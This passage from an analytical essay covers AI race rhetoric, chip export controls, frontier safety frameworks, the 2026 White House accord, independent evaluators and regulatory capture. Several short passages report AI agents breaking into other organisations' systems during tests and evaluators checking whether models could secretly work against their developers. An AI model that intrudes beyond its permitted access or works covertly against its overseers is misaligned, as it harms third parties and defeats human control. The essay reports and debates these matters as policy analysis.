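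They also left out enmity above 1, which would describe a team that prefers disaster to a rival's victory. Some officials might feel that way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recalled the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and feared that officials would accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

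### Who says there is a race?

Wang had himself told the president to race. In January 2025, the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, he ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post saying that America must win "the AI war". He was then chief executive of Scale AI, which had a $249 million Defense Department deal.

American fears of losing to China date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces how US technology companies used those fears, and one of the four summarised the findings for Transformer. In 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started a Manhattan Project for AGI, and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg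 told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests for powerful models, saying it would let China take the lead. OpenAI's 2025 comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

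These examples show how companies used the story. They are weaker evidence that it changed what governments did, since the Pentagon would have wanted AI anyway and SB 1047 had opponents with other reasons. The clearest sign that officials took up the idea came in 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The recommendation was not binding, but it explicitly proposed winning a race as a goal of policy.

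*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines the third step, where rules come to seem like handicaps. It uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. At the 2025 AI summit in Paris, for example, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armies and spy agencies. That same year, supporters of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws argued that the United States would lose to China without it.

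Abiri argues that sacrificing safeguards for speed makes sense only if three things are true: a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow companies down a lot, and racing without safeguards makes the country safer. He disputes the first with figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Much of the research he cites on the second is about environmental rules, which often cost industry less than it predicted. This is weak evidence about a rule that delays a frontier model's release until testers have finished. He responds to the third by arguing that unsupervised AI would also help other countries' hackers and bioweapon makers.

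His first point is also a problem for anyone who wants to race now and be careful later, because if rivals catch up within months, the leader has only those months to spend on safety.

The companies had commercial reasons to bring up China, and would probably have done so even if nobody had ever worked in AI governance. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the arms-race story as a "critical asset" for American AI firms because it wins them government support. But people worried about AI safety also contributed ideas. According to Transformer, three ideas spread among US officials after ChatGPT's release: AGI would come soon, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. People worried about existential risk had discussed all three for years, mostly as reasons for caution.

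According to *A Costly Illusion of Control*, by the analyst Paul Triolo in the Cairo Review, the concern in 2021 and 2022 was that anybody might misuse advanced AI. It then narrowed to China, as an authoritarian state that might misuse AI or reach AGI first, and policy settled on two aims: helping American companies pursue AGI and slowing China down. If Triolo is right, a general warning about dangerous technology became a reason to help American companies build it.

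The newsletter Transformer names some of the institutions involved. Open Philanthropy funded the think tanks RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as well as a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is also its own main funder, which makes its criticism more believable. But funding a think tank is only weak evidence of having caused a president's advisers to believe what they do.

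### *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was meant to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people. In June 2024, after leaving the company, he published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays. In one of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military and economic advantage, and that the survival of the free world was at stake. He called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy to keep the United States ahead.

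Aschenbrenner presented this partly as a safety plan. A country with a healthy lead could use some of it to do extra alignment work at the most dangerous moment. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for joining a system to stop the spread of dangerous AI.

Rendall and colleagues doubt almost every part of the plan. China would have to let the United States approach overwhelming power, although states have started wars to prevent that kind of shift. The United States would then have to either frighten China into accepting the deal or disarm it with tolerable losses. It would also have to care about safety once it had won, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. An American monopoly might also help a dictator take power in the United States.

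In their view, racing brings three dangers. The country that starts the race may lose it. The race may cause a war, because leaders would find it hard to judge AI's effect on the balance of power and each side might fear a surprise attack on its nuclear weapons. Both sides may also lose control of the AI. They admit that preventive war might be unlikely while leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction.

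The disagreement is mostly about whether anyone could control superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' views into three groups. The first group, which includes Aschenbrenner, thinks that whoever builds superintelligence first will be able to control it and dominate everyone else, so it sees coming second as the disaster. The second group expects equally rapid progress but thinks that nobody will be able to control the result, so winning would offer no protection. The third expects AI to replace a lot of human work without overturning the military balance. Someone in that group may welcome faster AI, and would consider race talk harmful mainly if it led to bad laws, wasted money or a needless quarrel with China.

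It is difficult to say how much Aschenbrenner influenced policy. His essays were widely read. Soon after publishing them, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and, according to Transformer, manages more than $1.5 billion. The commission called for a Manhattan Project five months after the essays came out, and the similarity suggests they may have influenced it. But the commission's job is to study rivalry with China, so it could have proposed a race without them.

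*AI 2027* (2025) is a story about the near future by the AI Futures Project. Its lead writer, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on governance at OpenAI. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, quotes a passage in which US defence officials consider what would happen if some AIs went rogue, but feel they have to keep developing more capable systems or "catastrophically lose to China". In one of the story's two endings, the developers slow down and life becomes wonderful, and in the other they race and humanity dies out.

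*AI 2027* warned against racing, but China being close behind drives its plot, so a reader could come away more frightened of China than of AI. Vance said in a May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He had been making similar points before *AI 2027* came out, so the interview doesn't show that he got the worry from Kokotajlo, only that reading the story hadn't removed it. The AI Futures Project has since published *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), which Rendall and colleagues list among proposals for international limits on AI.

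Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, thinks such scenarios rest on dubious extrapolation and help contractors sell weapons and AI companies attract investors. He puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at about zero. That is an extreme position. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 AI researchers collectively gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. But Lindsay's point that contractors and AI companies benefit from frightening scenarios doesn't depend on his forecast.

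### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration sharply restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. A WIRED investigation, which Transformer summarises, traced the key work to a few people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and in a White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford. The restrictions are probably the most consequential policy that people with such a background have helped bring about. A national commission on AI chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had also asked for tighter controls on chip-making equipment in 2021.

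Supporters of the controls say that Chinese companies that can't get enough chips will take longer to train dangerous systems, and that American companies with a bigger lead will have time to test theirs properly. The best evidence that the controls hurt Chinese companies is a complaint by the head of DeepSeek that his problem was chip bans and had never been money. Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted him at a Johns Hopkins debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand.

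Critics say export controls intensify the rivalry that makes AI dangerous. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect, in which harsher American measures lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a crisis there could be about AI as well as territory. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, opposed tight controls on commercial grounds, saying he would rather have Chinese AI running on American chips than give China a reason to build its own.

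In the race model, controls make the world safer only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity, and the two sides disagree about whether they do. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster was 40%. If the controls increase the lead to 0.4 and enmity stays the same, the leader's safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. If the controls also increase enmity to 0.8, safety falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster rises to 50%. Nobody has measured either increase in the real world.

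Abiri's figures on the shrinking gap don't prove that the controls failed. The gap closed while the controls were in force, but it might have closed sooner without them. The figures also compare finished models, and a Chinese company can produce a strong model but still have too few chips to run it for millions of customers or test hundreds of new ideas. A more serious objection is that the controls didn't require American companies to use their extra time for safety work. If the companies used it to build faster, the policy lengthened the lead but lost its main safety benefit.

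The Trump administration has since loosened the controls. In 2025 it allowed Nvidia to resume selling H20 chips to China. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that this angered many national security experts in Washington. The administration later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take these decisions as a sign that the US government hasn't consistently behaved as though it were in a race.

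Sacks and Biden's advisers meant different things by a race with China. For Sacks, America wins if the world runs on American technology, and selling chips helps. Biden's advisers feared that China would reach AGI first, so they withheld chips. The race was the stated reason for restricting exports and then for relaxing them, so race talk doesn't push policy in one predictable direction. The race model fits the Biden advisers' fear much better than it fits Sacks's aim, because a company that comes second in a contest for customers can still make money.

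### Would China race anyway?

If China is already trying to build superintelligence first, an American who says so is describing a race that already exists. Ó hÉigeartaigh examined whether it is in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), and concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In his view, the fiction is about what China is doing, but he calls it plausible, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that a leader in AI might at some point be able to make its advantage permanent.

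Chinese policy documents mostly support him. The AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national AI strategy, aims to spread AI through industry to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population, and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will explore ways to develop general AI. A serious state project would probably require gathering the country's computing power in one place, and the government has not done this. Chinese companies also spend far less than American ones. Zhipu AI, one of the best known, has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

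There is evidence on the other side. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Published plans would not reveal a secret programme, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China doesn't appear to be racing "at any rate in public". Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that Chinese companies have too few advanced chips and too little capital to bet everything on scaling up. If so, China's restraint may be partly a result of the export controls, and might not last if the chips became available.

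The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) thinks competition is real whatever advocates call it. He describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, and in June he saw little sign of an arms control agreement. The race between companies would exist even if China had no AI industry. OpenAI and Google were competing for researchers and customers long before most officials had heard of AGI.

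That limits the harm that talk about China can do, but doesn't eliminate it. Congress could impose the same safety rules on every American AI company, which would remove much of their reason to cut corners to compete with each other. One of the main arguments against such rules is that China would then win. Talk of a race with China can therefore prolong a race among American companies even if it has no effect in Beijing.

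There is little evidence that talk of a race has an effect in Beijing. Sacks, of New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said that this made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. His complaint is plausible and describes the harm that critics predict, but it is one remark from one meeting. China's response to an actual policy, the chip controls, is better documented. People who want to avoid a race probably have more reason to worry about their government's policies than about talk of a race.

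By contrast, Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, call the term "race" a misnomer. Even two governments that care only about themselves have some reason to cooperate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree to a moratorium on superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues offer a smaller example from the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It did so because it didn't want its enemy to lose control of a bomb. Similarly, neither the United States nor China should want the other to lose control of an AI.

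Saying this in Washington can be politically damaging. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists in spring 2026 and called for international cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of cosying up to Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Within days, the Wall Street Journal reported that the US and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

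Those talks came closer in September 2026, the same month that Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" After he met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Years of race talk had not prevented an agreement to talk. However, the announcement committed neither country to slow down, and the two governments described it differently. In its statement the next day, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

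## Does working with AI companies make unsafe development look acceptable?

The companies that tell officials they must race also employ safety researchers, publish safety policies and invite outsiders to test their models. Outside experts usually accept because they hope to find dangers early. But when a respected expert takes part, lawmakers and the public may conclude that the risks are under control and press less hard for binding rules. This effect, called legitimation, can happen even when nobody says anything false. A related term, safety-washing, means using the language or rituals of safety to make a product, company or practice look safer than it is.

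Some people make this charge against whole companies. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a debate in which the commentator Liron Shapira accepted that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried about AI. He thought their sincerity made things worse, because if people that worried still build it, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". His opponent, Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, wanted Anthropic to tell governments instead that it is well placed to handle the problem, but that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

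An expert who lends legitimacy to an AI company does harm only if the expert's involvement reassures people, the company's safeguards are weaker than they look, and something stronger, such as a law, was attainable. The reassurance is deserved if the safeguards work, and even a weak safeguard is a gain if no law was coming.

The third condition is the hardest to judge. Suppose a strong law would cut the risk of a catastrophe by ten percentage points and has a 30% chance of passing, so the expected cut is three points. A voluntary scheme would cut the risk by one point for certain. If the scheme lowers the law's chances to 15%, the total expected cut is 2.5 points (1 + 1.5), and the scheme has backfired. If it lowers them only to 25%, the total is 3.5 points and the scheme has helped. If it raises them to 40%, because legislators now have something to copy, the total is 5 points. These numbers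 are invented, but much of the argument over company safety policies is about whether they make a law more or less likely.

Someone who wants AI to develop faster may be glad when pressure for rules falls, but they still have reason to object if a company misleads them about a product they use.

### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, calls the promises in these frameworks if-then commitments, meaning that if a model becomes able to do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain protections in place.

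Each commitment starts with a threshold, such as a model being able to substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The company then tests the model, perhaps by asking it difficult laboratory questions or measuring how much better people plan an attack with its help. If the model reaches the threshold, the company has to add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and stronger security against theft of the model. Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

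These policies have changed what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its level 3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for weapons. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei lists aggressive filtering of biology requests among the company's costly safety measures. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, agrees that the measures Amodei lists were expensive.

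One weakness is that the company chooses the threshold, runs the test and judges the result. Another is that the test itself may be poor. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI. He says it is very difficult to get results that are informative outside the test setting. A model that answers a dangerous question has shown that it can, but one that fails to answer may only have needed a better prompt, so its failure is much weaker evidence that a product is safe.

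An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University makes the broader criticism that if-then commitments start with a hazard inside the model and reason forward, when they should start with harm to people and reason back. For example, filters can stop a chatbot from producing forbidden text, but its safety training becomes less reliable in long conversations, and some users have reported harm to their mental and physical health. This is a good reason not to rely on frameworks alone, but it is less persuasive for dangers that haven't yet caused any harm to reason back from.

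### From promise to law

Critics attacked the frameworks as soon as they appeared. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), Siméon Campos, who runs the French nonprofit SaferAI, objected that the policies never stated how much risk was acceptable and that their name suggested companies already knew how to scale responsibly. Some campaigners feared that governments would accept the policies in place of regulation. Christiano defended the policies the same month in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He thought voluntary policies made effective regulation more likely, and said he would have serious reservations about them if he believed the opposite.

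Later events partly support both sides. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws turn a practice that companies invented into a legal duty, as the defenders had hoped.

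But both laws let companies set their own thresholds. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). SB 53 allows such a change as long as the company publishes it with a justification.

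The argument that less careful rivals would take the lead was just as strong in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. Anyone who took a job there, praised the company or opposed a stricter law because of the pledge relied on a commitment that Anthropic withdrew in less than two and a half years, as its models were becoming much more capable.

Legal duties may also lead companies to promise less, since a company that can be fined for breaking a promise has an obvious reason to put its boldest promises in a document that doesn't expose it to fines. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI laws, complained that Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy. Mowshowitz lists Calvin's criticisms, including that the framework has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally.

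SB 1047, the California bill on safety testing that Newsom vetoed in 2024, is the best candidate for a stronger law that voluntary frameworks helped to defeat. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how companies in these debates told the public that their tests were rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments, while telling lawmakers that the same science was too young to support detailed rules. Amodei, for example, wrote to California that the science's "nascency" was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then made the voluntary system look even more rigorous. The paper compares this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that a larger fire has nothing to consume.

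Yew and Judge's quotations show that companies made these arguments, but not that the arguments worked. Anthropic eventually said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Newsom's main objection was that the bill singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. The two claims about testing are also easier to reconcile than Yew and Judge suggest, since a test can be good enough to justify extra precautions but too crude to write into a statute. Yew and Judge claim only that companies can use the tests to steer the law, not that the tests fail.

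The AI Now Institute makes a related complaint in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*. The US government had accepted that industry expertise should lead on AI safety, yet much of the industry fought California's proposed requirements, even though they covered only the largest companies and a narrow class of models. If companies support safety measures only while the measures are voluntary, experts who help design them should not assume that a law will follow.

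New York offers some evidence that a stronger law was possible. In June 2025, its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law close to California's. How much the existence of voluntary frameworks contributed to those changes is unclear, since technology companies would have lobbied against a ban on release anyway.

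### What companies mean by "safe"

Engineers had methods for judging dangerous machines long before AI systems were tested. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of taking over the vocabulary of safety engineering while discarding its meaning, which they call "safety revisionism".

They start with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the study of risk. Starr thought experts should estimate how dangerous a technology is, and society should decide how much danger to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers also grade the protective systems in hazardous plants by how often the systems fail when needed. The lowest grade permits failure up to 10% of the time, and the highest no more than 0.01%.

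A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a safety limit in a particular use and setting. Khlaaf and West point out that DeepMind's framework instead uses the safety case to help set the limit it is supposed to meet. Other proposals would have companies argue that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining that term or how unlikely such an event must be. Khlaaf and West contrast this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design for a particular kind of flying and have no test for vehicles in general.

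The comparison of texts is sound. Companies do use these words more loosely than engineers do, and an official who knows what a safety case means in a nuclear plant could easily be misled. But Khlaaf and West present no case in which an official approved a system because of the borrowed words, so they have argued, but not shown, that the new vocabulary is weakening military standards. They also dismiss fears about models acting on their own as speculative. That position was easier to defend in 2025 than it has been since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

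The lack of failure data is also a practical difficulty. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails because many valves have failed, but nobody has comparable records for an AI system that deliberately works around its safeguards. Khlaaf and West could reply that if nobody can estimate the failure rate, nobody should use the system where lives depend on it. That reply is strong when AI is used to choose military targets, but harder to apply to a general chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

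*Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and co-authors, identified a different problem. The researchers combined each model's results on tests of general ability into one score, for dozens of language models, and checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety tests. They did better on many popular ones, including some tests of ethics and truthfulness. A company could therefore train a bigger model, get better "safety" results and announce progress without having done any safety work. On some other tests, more capable models did worse because they knew more that would help someone make a weapon.

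Unlike the other two critiques, this one rests on measurements, but the models measured are now old. The correlation doesn't show that any company set out to deceive, or that the improvements are worthless, since a model that tells fewer falsehoods is safer for some purposes whatever caused the improvement. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) goes further and argues that scores on safety tests are not reliable evidence of how a model will behave once people use it, so regulators cannot treat them like crash tests for cars.

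There is less evidence that such claims reassure lawmakers. Yew and Judge cite a European Parliament document that said Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles, "ensures" that the model follows them. The method does not ensure this, and at least one public body had repeated a company's description of its method as fact, though the European Union regulated AI anyway.

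### September 2026: an essay and an accord

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on companies to increase AI's capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever others did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

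The essay was partly a response to the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports Amodei's warning that within 6 to 12 months, a slightly more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over large numbers of computers across the internet. OpenAI had allowed METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to investigate, and much of what the public knew about the agents' behaviour came from METR. In that case, working with a company made its AI look more dangerous and added to the pressure for action.

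Readers disagreed about Amodei's motives. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes views ranging from suspicion of a marketing ploy before Anthropic sold shares to the public to complaints that the proposal went nowhere near far enough. The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* welcomed the appeal but suspected an attempt to pre-empt government regulation just as pressure for it was growing. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* thought the plan would protect large companies from new competitors. But Amodei also asked for regulation of every frontier company in the United States, which fits better with trying to shape regulation than with trying to avoid it. Anthropic has since shared a draft federal bill with Congress that would override significant parts of state law, and Mowshowitz doubts that it is clearly better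 than no bill.

President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within days of the essay, but on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The one-page document describes four layers of control: each company monitors its models, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, brings in an independent auditor or evaluator, and has an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

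The accord is voluntary. It creates no penalties and names no agency to supervise the companies (The National Law Review, *Trump's AI Accord*). It also doesn't choose an auditor or a testing method (Kumari, *US AI accord*). A former negotiator for the US committee that screens foreign investment noticed that the signers "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and use the firmer "will" only when promising to meet regularly (Homeland Security Newswire, *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*). The full text is slightly stronger than that suggests, because the companies also say they are "committed to doing this" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

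Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology. Critics of legitimation worry about exactly this effect, because the companies had not yet done anything to earn the extra confidence. About a month later, scientists from 34 countries published an open letter calling voluntary commitments insufficient. They wanted a new body to set safety standards for the whole industry and keep a register of serious incidents, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*, a Polish news report.

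In September 2026 the president opposed binding rules, so the accord probably did little to displace stronger federal regulation. It could do more to displace it later, because if Congress wanted to pass a law in 2027, companies would argue that they already had auditors and board committees. But the accord also includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which a legislator could quote back to all six companies.

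### What the outside evaluators can do

The value of these promises depends on what evaluators are allowed to see and publish, who pays them, and whether anyone can stop a release because of what they find.

Anthropic has promised evaluators the most access. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They would be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about those models and talk to staff. Anthropic admitted that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

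OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the company would notice. They will see selected models, training data and monitoring records, including some from unreleased models. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of groups but considers the agreements well short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. If Mowshowitz is right that OpenAI is retreating, the accord, a weaker promise made in late September, has already given the company a way to avoid keeping the stronger one Altman made two weeks earlier.

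Access is worth little to the public if evaluators can't report what they learn. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. These terms are fairly good because readers will at least know that something is missing, even if they can't tell whether it matters.

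Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that is true, evaluators will learn less, whatever their contracts allow.

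A company's own account is a poor substitute. After Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, the company told Congress in a letter that a badly configured test explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did. According to Calvin's list of complaints, it later walked back the letter.

Paying evaluators is a harder problem, because few people other than the companies have both the money and a reason to spend it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* describes a letter that more than 100 researchers, including Hinton, signed in September, setting out minimum conditions for independence. Under these conditions, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. Accenture does badly on the second condition, because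 it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI and in December 2025 set up a business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to its clients.

Anthropic is also paying for Accenture's evaluation work directly, although it says the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. Anthropic announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity for such work, whereas The American Conservative reported that Anthropic was paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. Even if no payment depends on a particular finding, a contractor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to please its client. Yew and Judge compare this arrangement to banks paying credit rating agencies to rate their bonds before the financial crisis.

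METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic has discussed having METR take part using its own funds. David Sacks and others still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Few people can test frontier models well, and many of them know one another, so an evaluator with no such ties may be less skilled. Public money would help with the payment problem but not with the shortage of skilled evaluators who lack these ties. Avani Desai (2026), whose own firm sells AI audits, fairly asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors.

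The companies still hold the power to stop a release. Anthropic describes its embedded evaluators as people who assess, verify and report, and says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. Under the accord, a committee of the company's own board makes sure the problems are fixed. Under SB 53, a company can be punished for breaking its framework, but the company decides what the framework forbids. Apollo's four months inside OpenAI end around March 2027. If Apollo finds that a model could work against its developers undetected, it can tell the public, but OpenAI will still decide whether to release the model.

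## Do AI rules favour the largest companies?

A law can take some of these decisions away from AI companies and still leave the largest of them further ahead of their rivals. This could happen in two ways, which critics often confuse. One is cost, since a small firm has less revenue to pay for lawyers, tests and reports. The other is regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. Legislators can write a law that ruins small firms without ever meeting a lobbyist, and a captured law may cost firms nothing because the industry has made sure it requires very little.

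An AI safety advocate might win a testing requirement that only the largest companies can afford, or give companies a safety argument for a bill they want for other reasons.

### Why the same rule costs a small firm more

Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer the same amount each year, whatever its size. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue for three imaginary firms, under a light law costing $2 million a year and a heavy one costing $50 million.

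| Yearly revenue | Light law ($2 million) | Heavy law ($50 million) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | 500% |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 10% |
| $65 billion | 0.003% | 0.08% |

If the smallest firm keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, it earns $1 million a year, and the light law turns that into a loss of $1 million. Either law would have little effect on the largest firm, which might even gain. Suppose some small rivals close and the largest firm picks up an extra $100 million in sales, of which it keeps $10 million. After paying $2 million to comply, it is $8 million better off than without the law, even if it lobbied against it.

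Legislators can exempt small firms. California's SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which protects the small firms in the top row of the table but not the challenger in the middle row. Under a heavy law, a challenger that had just crossed the threshold would pay 10% of its revenue, while its largest competitor would pay less than a tenth of one percent. It is hard to say which column real AI laws belong in, because the most expensive duty is likely to be an outside audit, and nobody has settled what an audit of a frontier model should include.

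Thresholds also go out of date. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025), a policy researcher who is wary of a central AI regulator, estimates that a costly AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. If he is right, a law covering every model above a fixed level of ability would, after two years, reach firms with a hundredth of the budget. Ball would rather regulate companies than models. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) suggests that company-based rules might apply once a developer's yearly spending on research or computing passes a set amount. A company that spends $1 billion a year on research can't easily claim that a rule costing $2 million to follow shuts it out of the market.

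### Bootleggers and Baptists

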